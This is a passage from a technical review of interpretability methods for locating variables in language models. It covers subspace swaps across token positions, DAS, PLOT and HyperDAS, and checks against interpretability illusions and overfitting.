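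A sensible order is to swap each position alone, then increasingly large sets, then all positions together, and finally to remove the subspace instead of swapping it. A toy version of Mara's story shows why single swaps aren't enough. Suppose three positions each hold +1 if her goal is the harbour and −1 if it is the station, and a later layer uses the sign of their sum. In the base run, the sum is 3. Swapping one position lowers it to 1, which still means the harbour. Swapping two lowers it to −1, and the output changes. Someone who tried only single swaps would wrongly conclude that none of the positions matters.

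Twenty positions have over a million possible subsets, so in practice researchers sample random subsets of each size. Swapping all positions except one also helps, because it shows whether any single unswapped position is enough to preserve the model's original output.

These swaps test sufficiency. A set of positions is sufficient for a variable, at a given layer and in a given subspace, if swapping it produces the predicted output while everything else keeps its base values. Necessity is a separate property: a set is necessary if the model can no longer do the task without the information it holds. To test this, we remove the subspace,

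h′ = h − P h,

or replace its content with the average μ over many prompts,

h′ = h − P(h − μ).

With the numbers above, removal turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. If the average value along u is 1.5, the second formula gives (1.7, 0.6). The second formula disrupts the model less, because later layers may rely on the average even when it carries no information about the variable.

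Removal can separate two cases that look alike when we only swap.

| Arrangement | Swap one | Swap all | Remove one | Remove all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, each enough when the others are missing | Little or no change | Output follows the source | No harm | Task fails |
| Parts, all of them needed | Output rarely follows the source | Output follows the source | Task fails | Task fails |

When there are many positions, the test has to remove more of them at once. If twenty positions each contribute a twentieth of a signal, removing one does as little harm as removing a spare copy. Removing half of them would distinguish the two cases, because the remaining copies would still be enough, while half the signal might not be.

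### Why a complete swap always succeeds

The layers above the swap compute their output only from the vectors at the layer where the swap happens. If F stands for those layers, the base run's output is F(b_1, …, b_T). Replacing the whole vector at every position changes this to F(s_1, …, s_T), which is the source run's output by definition. This holds for any two prompts of equal length and any model, even an untrained one, so it provides no evidence about whether the model represents any variable.

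A swap can be complete even if it covers only a few tokens. Suppose the two prompts are identical up to "She wants to reach the" and then name different places. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the vectors before the place name are the same in both runs. Swapping whole vectors at "harbour", the comma, "so", "she" and "turned" therefore reproduces the source run exactly.

A joint swap is informative only if the subspace is small, but a small subspace isn't sufficient. If the prompts differ only in the goal, the differences s − b may lie in a few directions, including those that encode the finished answer. Swapping a small subspace that contains these directions will then reproduce the source run almost as well as a complete swap. Pairs in which the map changes along with Mara's goal avoid this problem.

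Swapping a random subspace of the same rank should also leave the output unchanged. On average, a random subspace of rank k contains k/d of the squared length of s − b, or 0.4 per cent for 16 directions out of 4,096. A test at one position therefore passes this control easily, but small disturbances at many positions can add up, so the control matters more in a joint test.

### Sweeping one position at a time

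For some variables, swapping the subspace at a single position is enough. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used DAS in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* to train a separate one-dimensional subspace for each layer and each part of a sentence. For example, the next word after "The men near the cabinet" should be "are", and swapping in the grammatical number from "The man near the cabinet" should change it to "is".

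Swaps worked at the beginning of the phrase in the early layers, at the words in between in the middle layers, and at the last position in the late layers. The pattern appeared in four models and three grammatical constructions, and subspaces trained on one language often worked in others. As a control, Boguraev and colleagues applied the same swaps but measured the odds between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run", and the effect was consistently weaker.

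So the number seems to move along the sentence in deeper layers, and a sweep has to cover many layers to follow it. But single swaps can't establish whether two positions hold the number at the same layer. Where a part of the sentence had several tokens, the researchers swapped a pooled vector for all of them, so some of these "single" positions cover more than one token.

Other sweeps locate a variable by component. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They patched individual attention layers and MLPs in 71 prompt pairs with explicit time horizons. Among the attention layers, layer 24 had the greatest effect, followed by layer 21. The MLPs in layers 31 and 35 also ranked highly.

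This identifies which layers matter, but not at which tokens. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked at the four tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the first token and separated cleanly by the last. This suggests where the choice is determined, but activations can separate at a token even if later layers don't use that difference to determine the choice. In the same model, a probe for the preference was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2 per cent), while adding a preference vector to the activations worked best at layers 19 to 22.

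### Replacing the worked examples

Cheng and Zhang found almost the opposite of the grammatical results. Although their probe was perfectly accurate, no swap at a single position transferred the task in any layer. The joint swap at layer 8 succeeded 96 per cent of the time for their best pair of tasks, making the model capitalise a word it should have repeated. They report an average of 16.7 per cent over all 56 pairs, but the individual results in their published matrix average about 12 per cent, with 43 pairs at zero.

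The single-position result comes from a limited set of positions. The full sweeps covered two, the last token of the examples and the first token of the new word. At layer 8, where the joint swap works best, Cheng and Zhang also tried random single answer tokens, again without success. Most other combinations of layer and position remain untested, though there is no sign of an exception in the results.

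They then enlarged the set of answer tokens, using ten random subsets of each size and averaging over three pairs of tasks that transfer well.

| Answer tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, per cent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90 |

Choosing the tokens systematically didn't help. Replacing the first or last token of every answer, or the complete answer of one example, gave 0 per cent. Replacing every second token gave 2 per cent.

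Cheng and Zhang found that adding strong noise at the last token of the examples did no harm at any layer. This fits better with the answer tokens carrying copies of the same information than with their conclusion that each token contributes necessary information. But they added noise at only one position at a time, so the signal could still consist of many small contributions.

Another clue comes from a control in which they shuffled the source activations among the positions. The main text reports 0 per cent transfer for this control, but the results table shows 55 per cent for the best pair, compared with 95 per cent when the activations are in the right order. In an appendix, Cheng and Zhang attribute this to some activations landing on compatible positions by chance. We would also expect this result if many positions held similar content, because shuffling copies changes little, whereas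 shuffling distinct parts should destroy the signal. The 55 per cent figure represents 11 successes in only 20 prompts.

These swaps also replaced whole vectors of 3,072 numbers, or about 58,000 across 19 tokens, so the experiment can't identify a subspace. Cheng and Zhang list the search for one as future work. Replacing all the example tokens is close to a complete swap, because only the new query keeps its own activations.

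Transfer failed surprisingly often. For the best pair of tasks, it was 5 per cent after the first layer, rose to 96 per cent at layer 8, and fell to 30 per cent at layer 12 and 10 per cent at layer 16. If the activations had come from one source prompt and gone in just after the first layer, the intervention would have been almost the same as rewriting the examples in the text, so nearly every pair should have transferred.

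The fall occurs because the query has by then already received the relevant information from the examples. The low start probably comes from Cheng and Zhang's method of inserting activations averaged over ten source prompts. In the lowest layers, this average mixes ten different words. By layer 8, the activations apparently have enough in common for their average to represent the task.

The low average over 56 pairs may therefore partly reflect the averaging and not how the model stores tasks. Mismatched positions could also lower the average. When the source task was to repeat a word twice and the prompt asked for a word to appear N times, transfer was 100 per cent for N = 2 and 0 per cent for N = 3 or 4, where the answers have different lengths. But the best pair also has answers of slightly different lengths, so length can't be the whole explanation.

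Some of the successes may also be easier than they look. In one pair, the prompt's task is doubling a number and the source task is capitalisation. Transfer was 100 per cent, but a number has no capital form, so copying the number would count as a success.

Cheng and Zhang also describe the query as necessary but not sufficient. Adding noise at its first token reduced accuracy by 53 to 100 per cent in layers 0 to 14, while swapping that token never transferred the task. But the token is part of the word the model has to transform, so the noise may have destroyed the word and left the task intact. At layer 14, replacing the token's activation with an average from another task left accuracy at 93 per cent. The damage at that layer therefore seems to come mainly from the noise, which was three times as large as the activations' normal variation.

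### When joint damage exceeds the sum

Measuring the damage from corrupting several positions both separately and together gives more information than either measurement alone. If two positions hold copies of the same variable, corrupting one has no effect but corrupting both ruins the result, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects. If the model needs both positions, corrupting either one already ruins the result, so the joint damage is smaller than the sum. If the positions contribute independently, the joint damage equals the sum.

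Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, made this comparison for how Llama 2-7B assembles words from fragments. They split words that the model normally reads as one token into several tokens. To test whether the model had put a word back together, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation at its last fragment in layer 30 and the activation for the unsplit word.

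The information has to travel from the first fragment to the last, because words such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion" differ only in the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter formed pairs like this in which the model reassembled one word well and the other badly. They replaced the activations at the middle fragments in the successful run with those from the failed run. The middle fragments are the same in both words, so if the swap makes reassembly worse, the cause must be information that those positions had picked up from the first fragment.

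Each middle position mattered in only two or three layers, and those layers were about one deeper for each later position. It looks as if each position passes information to the next. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered the similarity by up to 9 per cent in three-fragment words and 21 per cent in five-fragment words. The drop was larger than the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately, by a factor of 1.4 in four-fragment words and 1.6 in five-fragment words.

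Busigin and Pinter interpret this as partial redundancy, with each relay compensating when another fails. That is plausible, but some of the excess may come from using cosine similarity to measure the damage. Turning a vector 10 degrees away from a perfect match lowers its cosine similarity by 0.015, while turning it 20 degrees lowers the similarity by 0.060. Two corruptions that each turn the vector 10 degrees in the same direction therefore do twice as much damage together as the sum of their separate effects, even without redundancy. The distortion is smaller when the match is imperfect to begin with, as it is here. Repeating the comparison with the vectors' displacement could test this, because displacement adds up when the contributions do.

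The same comparison works for model components. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) followed the eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B through training, using a bracket-closing task. They measured the margin by which the correct closing bracket outscored a wrong one. At training step 32,000, removing all eight heads together reduced this margin by 2.80, while the effects of removing each head alone added up to only 0.46, even with any increases counted as reductions. By the end of training, the figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so the heads' contributions had become almost additive, although the intact model's margin was nearly the same at both points.

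### Removing a subspace at every position

Ji and colleagues also removed a subspace while leaving the rest of each activation in place. To close brackets correctly, the model must track which ones are still open and the order in which they were opened. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket must be "}". Computer scientists call such a list a stack, because the last item added is the first to come off.

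They fitted a code for the stack, with six slots and four types of bracket. Each slot has one direction for whether it is occupied and three for the bracket type, because the four types' offsets add up to zero. That gives 6 × (1 + 3) = 24 dimensions. They removed this subspace at every position from the outputs of five MLPs and three attention heads in the early layers. In a second test, they removed a three-dimensional subspace for the answer from 15 later components. The table gives the share of closing brackets that the model predicted correctly.

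| Removed subspace | Accuracy, per cent | With random subspaces of equal rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | |
| Stack, 24 dimensions | 14.8 | 58.4 to 62.6 |
| Answer, 3 dimensions | 39.3 | 60.4 to 61.8 |

This is fairly strong evidence that the model needs the stack directions. Removing the stack subspace from the whole group also had a much greater effect than removing it from individual members. The loss was 46.6 percentage points for the group, compared with 2.5 for the MLP in layer 1 alone and 18.7 for the one in layer 3. Removing the subspace in layer 2 made no real difference.

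Matching the rank doesn't make the random subspaces as disruptive to remove as the fitted one. The fitted stack code accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in the residual stream at layer 5. Twenty-four random directions out of 2,048 would account for about 1 per cent on average, so removing them changes the activations much less. A stricter control would remove other directions with the same variance, such as those that encode position in the string.

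The accuracy of a probe for the type of bracket in the stack's first slot also fell, from 79 to 45 per cent. Chance is about 25 per cent, so some information survived. This is expected, since the brackets are still in the text and other components can read them. In a small test on 177 closing brackets in natural text, removing the stack subspace lowered the model's accuracy from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. The subspace therefore matters in natural text too, though less than in the artificial strings used to find it.

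How one removes information can change the result. When Ji and colleagues set the output of the eight first-layer heads to zero, the margin on artificial strings fell by 1.78, but it fell by only 0.14 when they replaced that output with its average at each position. Later layers apparently depend on something close to a constant from these heads, and hardly at all on how their output varies between strings. The methods differed less in natural text, where the margin fell by 2.28 with zeroing and 1.69 with averaging.

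The opposite test keeps a subspace and removes everything else. Ji and colleagues restricted the outputs of 24 components to subspaces for the current token, the stack, the position and the answer, and the model retained 76 per cent of its margin. But it retained 90 per cent when restricted to ordinary principal components, with 128 directions for each MLP and 64 for each head. The test therefore shows that the named subspaces contain much of what the model needs, but not that they are special, since the evidence for that comes from removing them.

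Because the removal covered every position, it doesn't show where in the text the model stores the stack. The model might store it at each opening bracket, at the latest token, or at both. Removing the same 24 dimensions at one kind of position at a time, then at several together, would show which.

### Searching for the positions automatically

Running DAS at every position and layer is slow, and trying every set of positions is impossible. PLOT narrows the search by comparing the effects of swaps. For each variable in the causal model, Chang and colleagues record how swapping it changes the output, which they call its signature. They do the same for each candidate site in the network, where a site can be a whole layer, a block of coordinates or a few principal components. A site that carries the variable should have a signature similar to the variable's.

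The matching uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections at the lowest total cost. If u_i is the signature of variable i and v_j that of site j, the method looks for weights Π_ij that

minimise Σ_ij Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖²,

where each variable has the same total weight to distribute over the sites. A small extra term makes the problem easier to solve and spreads the weights somewhat. In large searches, a further relaxation lets irrelevant sites receive almost no weight.

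PLOT can use the best sites directly. It keeps the K sites with the highest weights, rescales these to add up to 1, and applies

h′ = b + λ Σ_j w_j P_j (s − b),

with K and λ chosen on separate pairs. If K sites have equal weights, λ = K gives an ordinary swap. A larger λ pushes the activation beyond the source's value, perhaps to a point the model would never reach by itself, so reports of success should include λ.

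Alternatively, PLOT can narrow the search for DAS. On the multiple-choice task about colours in Gemma-2-2B, a full DAS search over layers took about 510 minutes and averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy. DAS restricted to the layers PLOT selected took 25 minutes and averaged 87.5 per cent. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, PLOT also chose among four time steps, and the restricted search matched the full one at 99.1 per cent.

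The language-model experiment searched only the layers at the final token, so it doesn't show whether PLOT can find the right tokens in a text. Copies of a variable at several tokens could be a problem for that search, as they are for DAS, because PLOT computes each site's signature from a swap at that site alone. The signatures use probabilities, so they can register shifts too small to change the answer, but those shifts may be hard to distinguish from noise. Including groups of tokens among the candidate sites could remedy this.

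HyperDAS selects tokens and the subspace together. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second transformer that receives a description such as "the country of a city", along with the activations of Llama3-8B on a base and a source prompt. It scores every pair of tokens from the two prompts, and swaps activations between the pairs with the highest scores. It also adapts a shared 128-dimensional subspace to the description by reflecting it,

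R = R′ (I − 2 v v^T / v^T v),

where R′ is the shared subspace and v a vector computed from the description. Reflection keeps the directions perpendicular, so the network only has to produce v.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark in which a swap should change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leave others, such as its language, unchanged. The score averages the success rates for these two requirements. With a separate network for each of five entity types, HyperDAS scored 84.7 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for a version of DAS that always used the entity's last token. HyperDAS selected more than one token 53 per cent of the time.

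This does not yet show that half of these attributes are distributed across positions. HyperDAS selects whatever tokens raise its score, and inserting information at a token can work even if the model never stored it there. Sun and colleagues raise this concern, and their training runs show how it can happen. Without a penalty on matching one source token to many base tokens, the network copied the entity's last token into most of the base prompt. With too strong a penalty, it blended activations from all over the source prompt. Both versions scored about 94 per cent when they could use weighted mixtures, but the blended version failed completely when each base token had to receive the activation of a single source token.

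They also had to hide part of the base prompt from the network. Otherwise, the network could detect which attribute was being queried and intervene only when the answer was supposed to change, which would let it score highly without finding the attribute's subspace.

The final version often reads and writes at different positions. For cities with three-token names, it took the information from the last token of the name in at least 95 per cent of source prompts, but usually inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base prompt. If a position stores a variable, both reading and writing should work there. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric variant that treats the two prompts alike. For cities it scored 83.9 per cent, slightly more than the final version's 82.4, so the gain over a fixed token doesn't depend on this mismatch. For verbs, the symmetric variant scored only 62.6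 per cent, against 96.0 for the final version and 77.0 for the fixed token. Either its training failed on verbs, or much of the final version's success with them comes from inserting information where the model doesn't normally store it.

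## How subspace results mislead and how to check them

HyperDAS may have changed the model's answers about verbs by inserting information where the model doesn't normally store it. Any method that chooses a subspace by its effect on the output has this weakness, because the score doesn't depend on how the swap produces the effect. The swap may act through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, or it may transfer a different quantity that usually leads to the same answer.

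### Dormant directions

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 or −1, depending on the variable, but has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would affect later layers, but it is 0 in every ordinary run. The variable therefore can't affect the output through this activation.

A swap can still make it look as if it does. Take the base activation b = (−1, 0), the source activation s = (1, 0) and the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The dot products with u are −1/√2 for b and 1/√2 for s, so the swap adds √2 u, which is (1, 1):

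h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. Swapping the other way gives (0, −1). From the output alone, we would conclude that the model stores a two-valued variable here and uses it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. In their terms, the first number is causally disconnected and the second is dormant. Swapping the first number alone, or both numbers, gives (1, 0), which later layers treat exactly like the base. Swapping only the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. It is therefore a warning sign if swapping part of an activation changes the output but swapping all of it does not.

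DAS tends to find such directions if they exist. For a direction at an angle α to the first axis, the swap changes the second number by 2 cos α sin α, or sin 2α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so training favours an equal mixture of the two axes.

MLP layers provide both ingredients. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP expands its input into a hidden vector of 3,072 numbers, which an output matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden vector have no effect on the MLP's output. If the residual stream contains a variable, the hidden vector will usually reflect it too, even if the MLP plays no part in the task. Because the MLP's output can point in almost any direction, some change to the hidden vector will produce the desired effect.

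Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

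They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in that MLP's hidden vector and one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then measured what percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the correct name each swap removed. If a swap removes more than 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Preference removed, per cent | Answers changed, per cent |
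|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden vector | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name-picking heads can read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Unlike the residual-stream direction, the MLP direction gets most of its effect from a part that can't affect the output by itself, as in the two-number example.

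The problem also occurs at higher ranks. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP's hidden vector removed 62 per cent of the preference and changed 13 per cent of the answers. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the subspace's directions into a connected and a disconnected part, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace that contains both. In the two-number example, this amounts to swapping both numbers. This removed only 17 per cent of the preference and changed 2 per cent of the answers. In the residual stream, the same test left the effect about as large as before.

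### The reply, and what remains of the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They count finding a direction that changes only 4 per cent of answers as a failed search, since GPT-2 gets about 92 per cent of these sentences right. This is a fair point, because anyone using the standard accuracy score would have rejected the MLP direction.

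They also argue that the preference measure can overstate an effect. For example, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference with no practical effect. But in this experiment the model initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and removing 47 per cent of that preference reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change for one component.

Makelov and colleagues' second experiment had a higher success rate. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they fitted a direction that made GPT-2 XL give one fact's answer in place of the other's, such as "Rome" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. Changing the hidden vector along this direction often swapped the answer, but replacing the whole vector did not. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted and tested on the same pair, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. The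 conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), partly accepts this, noting that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both this paper and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

The reply's mathematical objection is weaker because it depends on a scaling error. Its example is a network with the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃, in which the third unit appears to carry x. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third unit's direction that the output ignores, only 20 per cent of the effect remained, so the check seemed to reject a genuine direction. They did not rescale the shortened vector to unit length, as a swap requires, and with rescaling the full effect remains.

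The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its full effect when rescaled, so we can't use this network to test whether the check works. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect the output, and the check reduces both candidates to that direction.

The two groups also disagree about whether to call the effect an "illusion". Wu and colleagues see it as an ordinary fact about distributed representations. The two-number example allows this reading, since we could say it contains two real signals, along (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects always cancel.

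Makelov and colleagues consider that possibility but think it unlikely to hold in every MLP between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This direction had a stronger effect than the original. That seems a good reason to side with them on the main point, because if random weights work as well, the swap shows that this location can control the output, but not that training put the variable there.

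They recommend searching the residual stream, because everything computed at a token passes through it. This makes the search less likely to find a dormant direction, but the search covers only one token, and later layers can still get the variable from other tokens.

Wu and colleagues also ran one of the few DAS searches over several positions at once. They joined the activations of the 16 tokens before the last one, at layer 7, and trained one direction in the combined vector of 12,288 numbers. This direction reached 3 per cent accuracy, compared with 70 per cent for the last token at layer 8. They conclude that the order of the names is not distributed across tokens.

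That conclusion goes too far. Their results suggest that in layer 8, attention adds most of this information to the last token, very probably from earlier tokens. Those tokens may hold it in more than one dimension, or only as a relation between the names.

### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-number example, the second number is always 0 until the swap sets it to 1. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem. A swap combines parts of two activations, and the combination may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

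The half circle that illustrated character counts had this problem, because copying one coordinate gave a point off the curve. Solid shapes such as discs have it too. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids it. Swaps avoid the problem only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others.

They also measured the problem in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and in the model from the price task. Adding differences of means, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders and swapping subspaces found by Boundless DAS all moved activations away from their normal distribution. The results can still be correct, because an altered activation has the same effect as a normal one if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part, or use only the sign of a number whose size is unusual.

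A small network shows how it can do harm. It classifies an activation h as A if the sum of three units is above zero, and as B otherwise:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Classes A and B each have two ordinary activations. The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B activation should turn it into an A activation.

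| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the two A activations: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change succeeds, but only through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary activation. The last row shows a related problem, since the network doesn't classify the average A activation as an A. This is a reason to be cautious about any intervention that inserts averages, including Cheng and Zhang's.

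The damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, which the network predicts when a number supplied by the context is large enough. Ordinary activations lead to C only when that number exceeds 1.25, but the altered one leads to C when it exceeds 0.75. Tests in which the number stays below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

Their remedy is to train the subspace with a second loss that keeps altered activations close to ordinary ones. For each swap, they look for ordinary inputs that already have the values the swap should produce, and average their activations to get a target h*. The added loss is

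L_CL = ½ ‖h_new − h*‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h*),

and a weight ε controls its influence relative to the usual DAS loss. In Mara's story, if the swap changes her goal to the station but keeps the base prompt's map, h* can come from a prompt that has that map and says she wants the station.

In the price task, a small ε brought the altered activations closer to normal without lowering accuracy. On artificial data with ten classes, Grant and colleagues used a version of the loss restricted to the relevant subspaces instead of the DAS loss. The altered activations' distance from the distribution of normal activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Subspaces trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

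The method requires inputs with the right combination of values, and h* may be unnatural, like the average A activation. Even when the swap brings activations closer to the normal range, it may still use routes such as unit 3.

Another problem with tests across positions is that each vector may look normal while the combination does not. If three tokens encode Mara's goal as the harbour and we change one to encode the station, the three no longer match. Checking each vector separately would miss this, but we could check whether probes at the three tokens still agree.

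### Maps that are too flexible

The swaps discussed so far are linear. Arad and colleagues' warning about constructed variables has a theoretical basis for nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. A successful alignment using such maps would therefore provide no information about the network.

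A lookup table illustrates how this can happen. Suppose every version of Mara's story produces a different activation. A table can then label each activation with the goal and the map in its prompt. To "swap the goal", we look up the base activation, change the goal in its label, and insert the activation listed under the new label. The model will give the predicted answer whenever it answers the prompt with the new goal correctly. This works even on the input vectors, before the first layer has computed anything, because the table separates the goal from the map, so the model doesn't have to.

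Restricting the search to linear subspaces rules out such tables, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to accept for a given gain in accuracy.

The restriction doesn't rule out dormant directions, which are linear and can have rank one. A linear search can also overfit, particularly across positions. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, one direction across 20 tokens has 81,920 adjustable numbers, and a few hundred counterfactual pairs do little to constrain them. Makelov and colleagues saw overfitting even at a single token. When their training sentences contained only two names, DAS did much better on those sentences than on new ones.

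For nonlinear methods, such as the extensions of DAS in the BlackboxNLP competition, a useful control is to train the same map on a task where it should fail. The task can use a network with random weights, or a variable from a causal model that other evidence has ruled out. If the map scores nearly as well on this task, its original score probably reflects the map's own flexibility more than what the network represents.

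### Subspaces that carry something else

A subspace may also hold a quantity that only correlates with the variable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar et al., 2026) studied subspaces for the language of a prompt. Earlier research had proposed that suppressing such subspaces in the middle layers helps models solve maths problems in many languages. Punglia and colleagues fitted the subspaces in four models, using the same problems in eleven languages. One of their methods computed the mean activation for each language and took the leading directions among those means.

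First, they measured how much of the difference between two translations of a problem lies in a ten-dimensional subspace of this kind. In the layers where this share was lowest, it ranged from 24.0 to 44.8 per cent on a second set of problems. A random subspace captures far less. But the ten directions along which activations varied most, found without language labels, captured slightly more than the language subspace in two of the four models. Comparing the language subspace only with random subspaces of equal rank would not have shown this.

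They then removed the subspace and tried to identify the language with a probe. In three of the models, removing it at the layer they selected reduced the existing probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36 per cent, but a new probe trained on the altered activations scored above 99.7 per cent. The removal had disrupted the directions that the existing probe used, but the language was still easy to read from other directions.

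Finally, they tested how removal affected Qwen2.5-7B's answers. The table compares the unaltered model with the setting that gave the most correct answers and the one that gave the most correct answers in the right language.

| Setting | Correct, per cent | In the right language, per cent | Both, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Half of a ten-dimensional subspace's content removed | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
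| One dimension removed completely | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

In the second row, the model solved more problems but often replied in a different language from the question. The third row is a small improvement on correctness and language together, but it is the best of 37 settings, so luck may explain part of it.

Punglia and colleagues also reproduced the gain without changing any activations. They left each problem in its original language but gave the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 rose by 3.42 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95.45 points. Changing the prompt alone can therefore produce a gain of this size, which weakens the argument that the subspace contained noise that interfered with reasoning.

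A test on Mara's goal should likewise score more than the predicted direction. After the swap, the model should still write grammatical English and answer correctly when asked where the market is.

### Alignments that work only for some prompts

An average score can also hide that a subspace works for some prompts and fails for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out which prompts it works for. They take prompts that the model answers correctly, swap the subspace between every pair in both directions, and record which pairs give the predicted answers both ways. They then search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of pairs succeed, and train a classifier to predict which group a new prompt belongs to. The classifier shows whether the grouping generalises, and helps to describe it.

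They first tried this on GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to compute (p and q) or r, where each of the three is true half the time. At one position, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold the final result, with 78 per cent accuracy, but the groups showed that it held only r. When "p and q" is false, the result equals r, so the two can't be told apart in those cases.

We can calculate that if a subspace carries only r and we swap it between random inputs, the output will match the source's final result 81 per cent of the time. An accuracy near 80 per cent is therefore what we would expect from a subspace that carries the wrong variable. Li and colleagues used the division between the groups to add "p and q" to the causal model as a separate variable, and found a nearly perfect subspace for it at a later position.

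They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts listing ten people and what each one did. The hypothesis was that the last token holds the list position of the person being asked about. Swaps gave the predicted answers in both directions for only 24 per cent of prompt pairs. They worked well among the first three people and the last, but poorly for the six in between, so the hypothesis describes only part of what the model does.

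But success within a group can be trivial. Li and colleagues trained a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B to change a city's language without changing its other attributes. Accuracy was 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. All the cities in each group share a language, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. The results within these groups are therefore not evidence that the subspace represents language, even for those cities.

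### Searching many positions and layers

A search over 30 layers, 20 positions and 5 ranks produces 3,000 scores. Suppose none of the subspaces has a real effect, chance accuracy is 50 per cent, and we score each subspace on 100 pairs. If the scores are independent, the best will still be about 68 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the best score expected by chance is somewhat lower, but 65 per cent would still be weak evidence of a real effect.

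As with probes, scoring on fresh data corrects for this. If there are too few pairs for that, one can repeat the entire search with the predicted answers shuffled among the pairs, record the best score each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real score. The best shuffled score is used because the researcher also picked the best real one.

The pattern of scores across activations can also help show whether a result is luck. Wu and colleagues searched seven kinds of activation across the layers of GPT-2 Small for the order of the names. In the residual stream at the last token, accuracy rose from 11 per cent before layer 8 to 69 per cent after it, and the output of that layer's attention heads scored 48 per cent. A lucky result would be unlikely to be this consistent across activations, or to agree with earlier research on the same heads.

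### A checklist, in order of cost

1. Break down the existing scores. Separate pairs in which the variable changes from those in which it stays the same, and look at each value and type of prompt. This needs no new runs.
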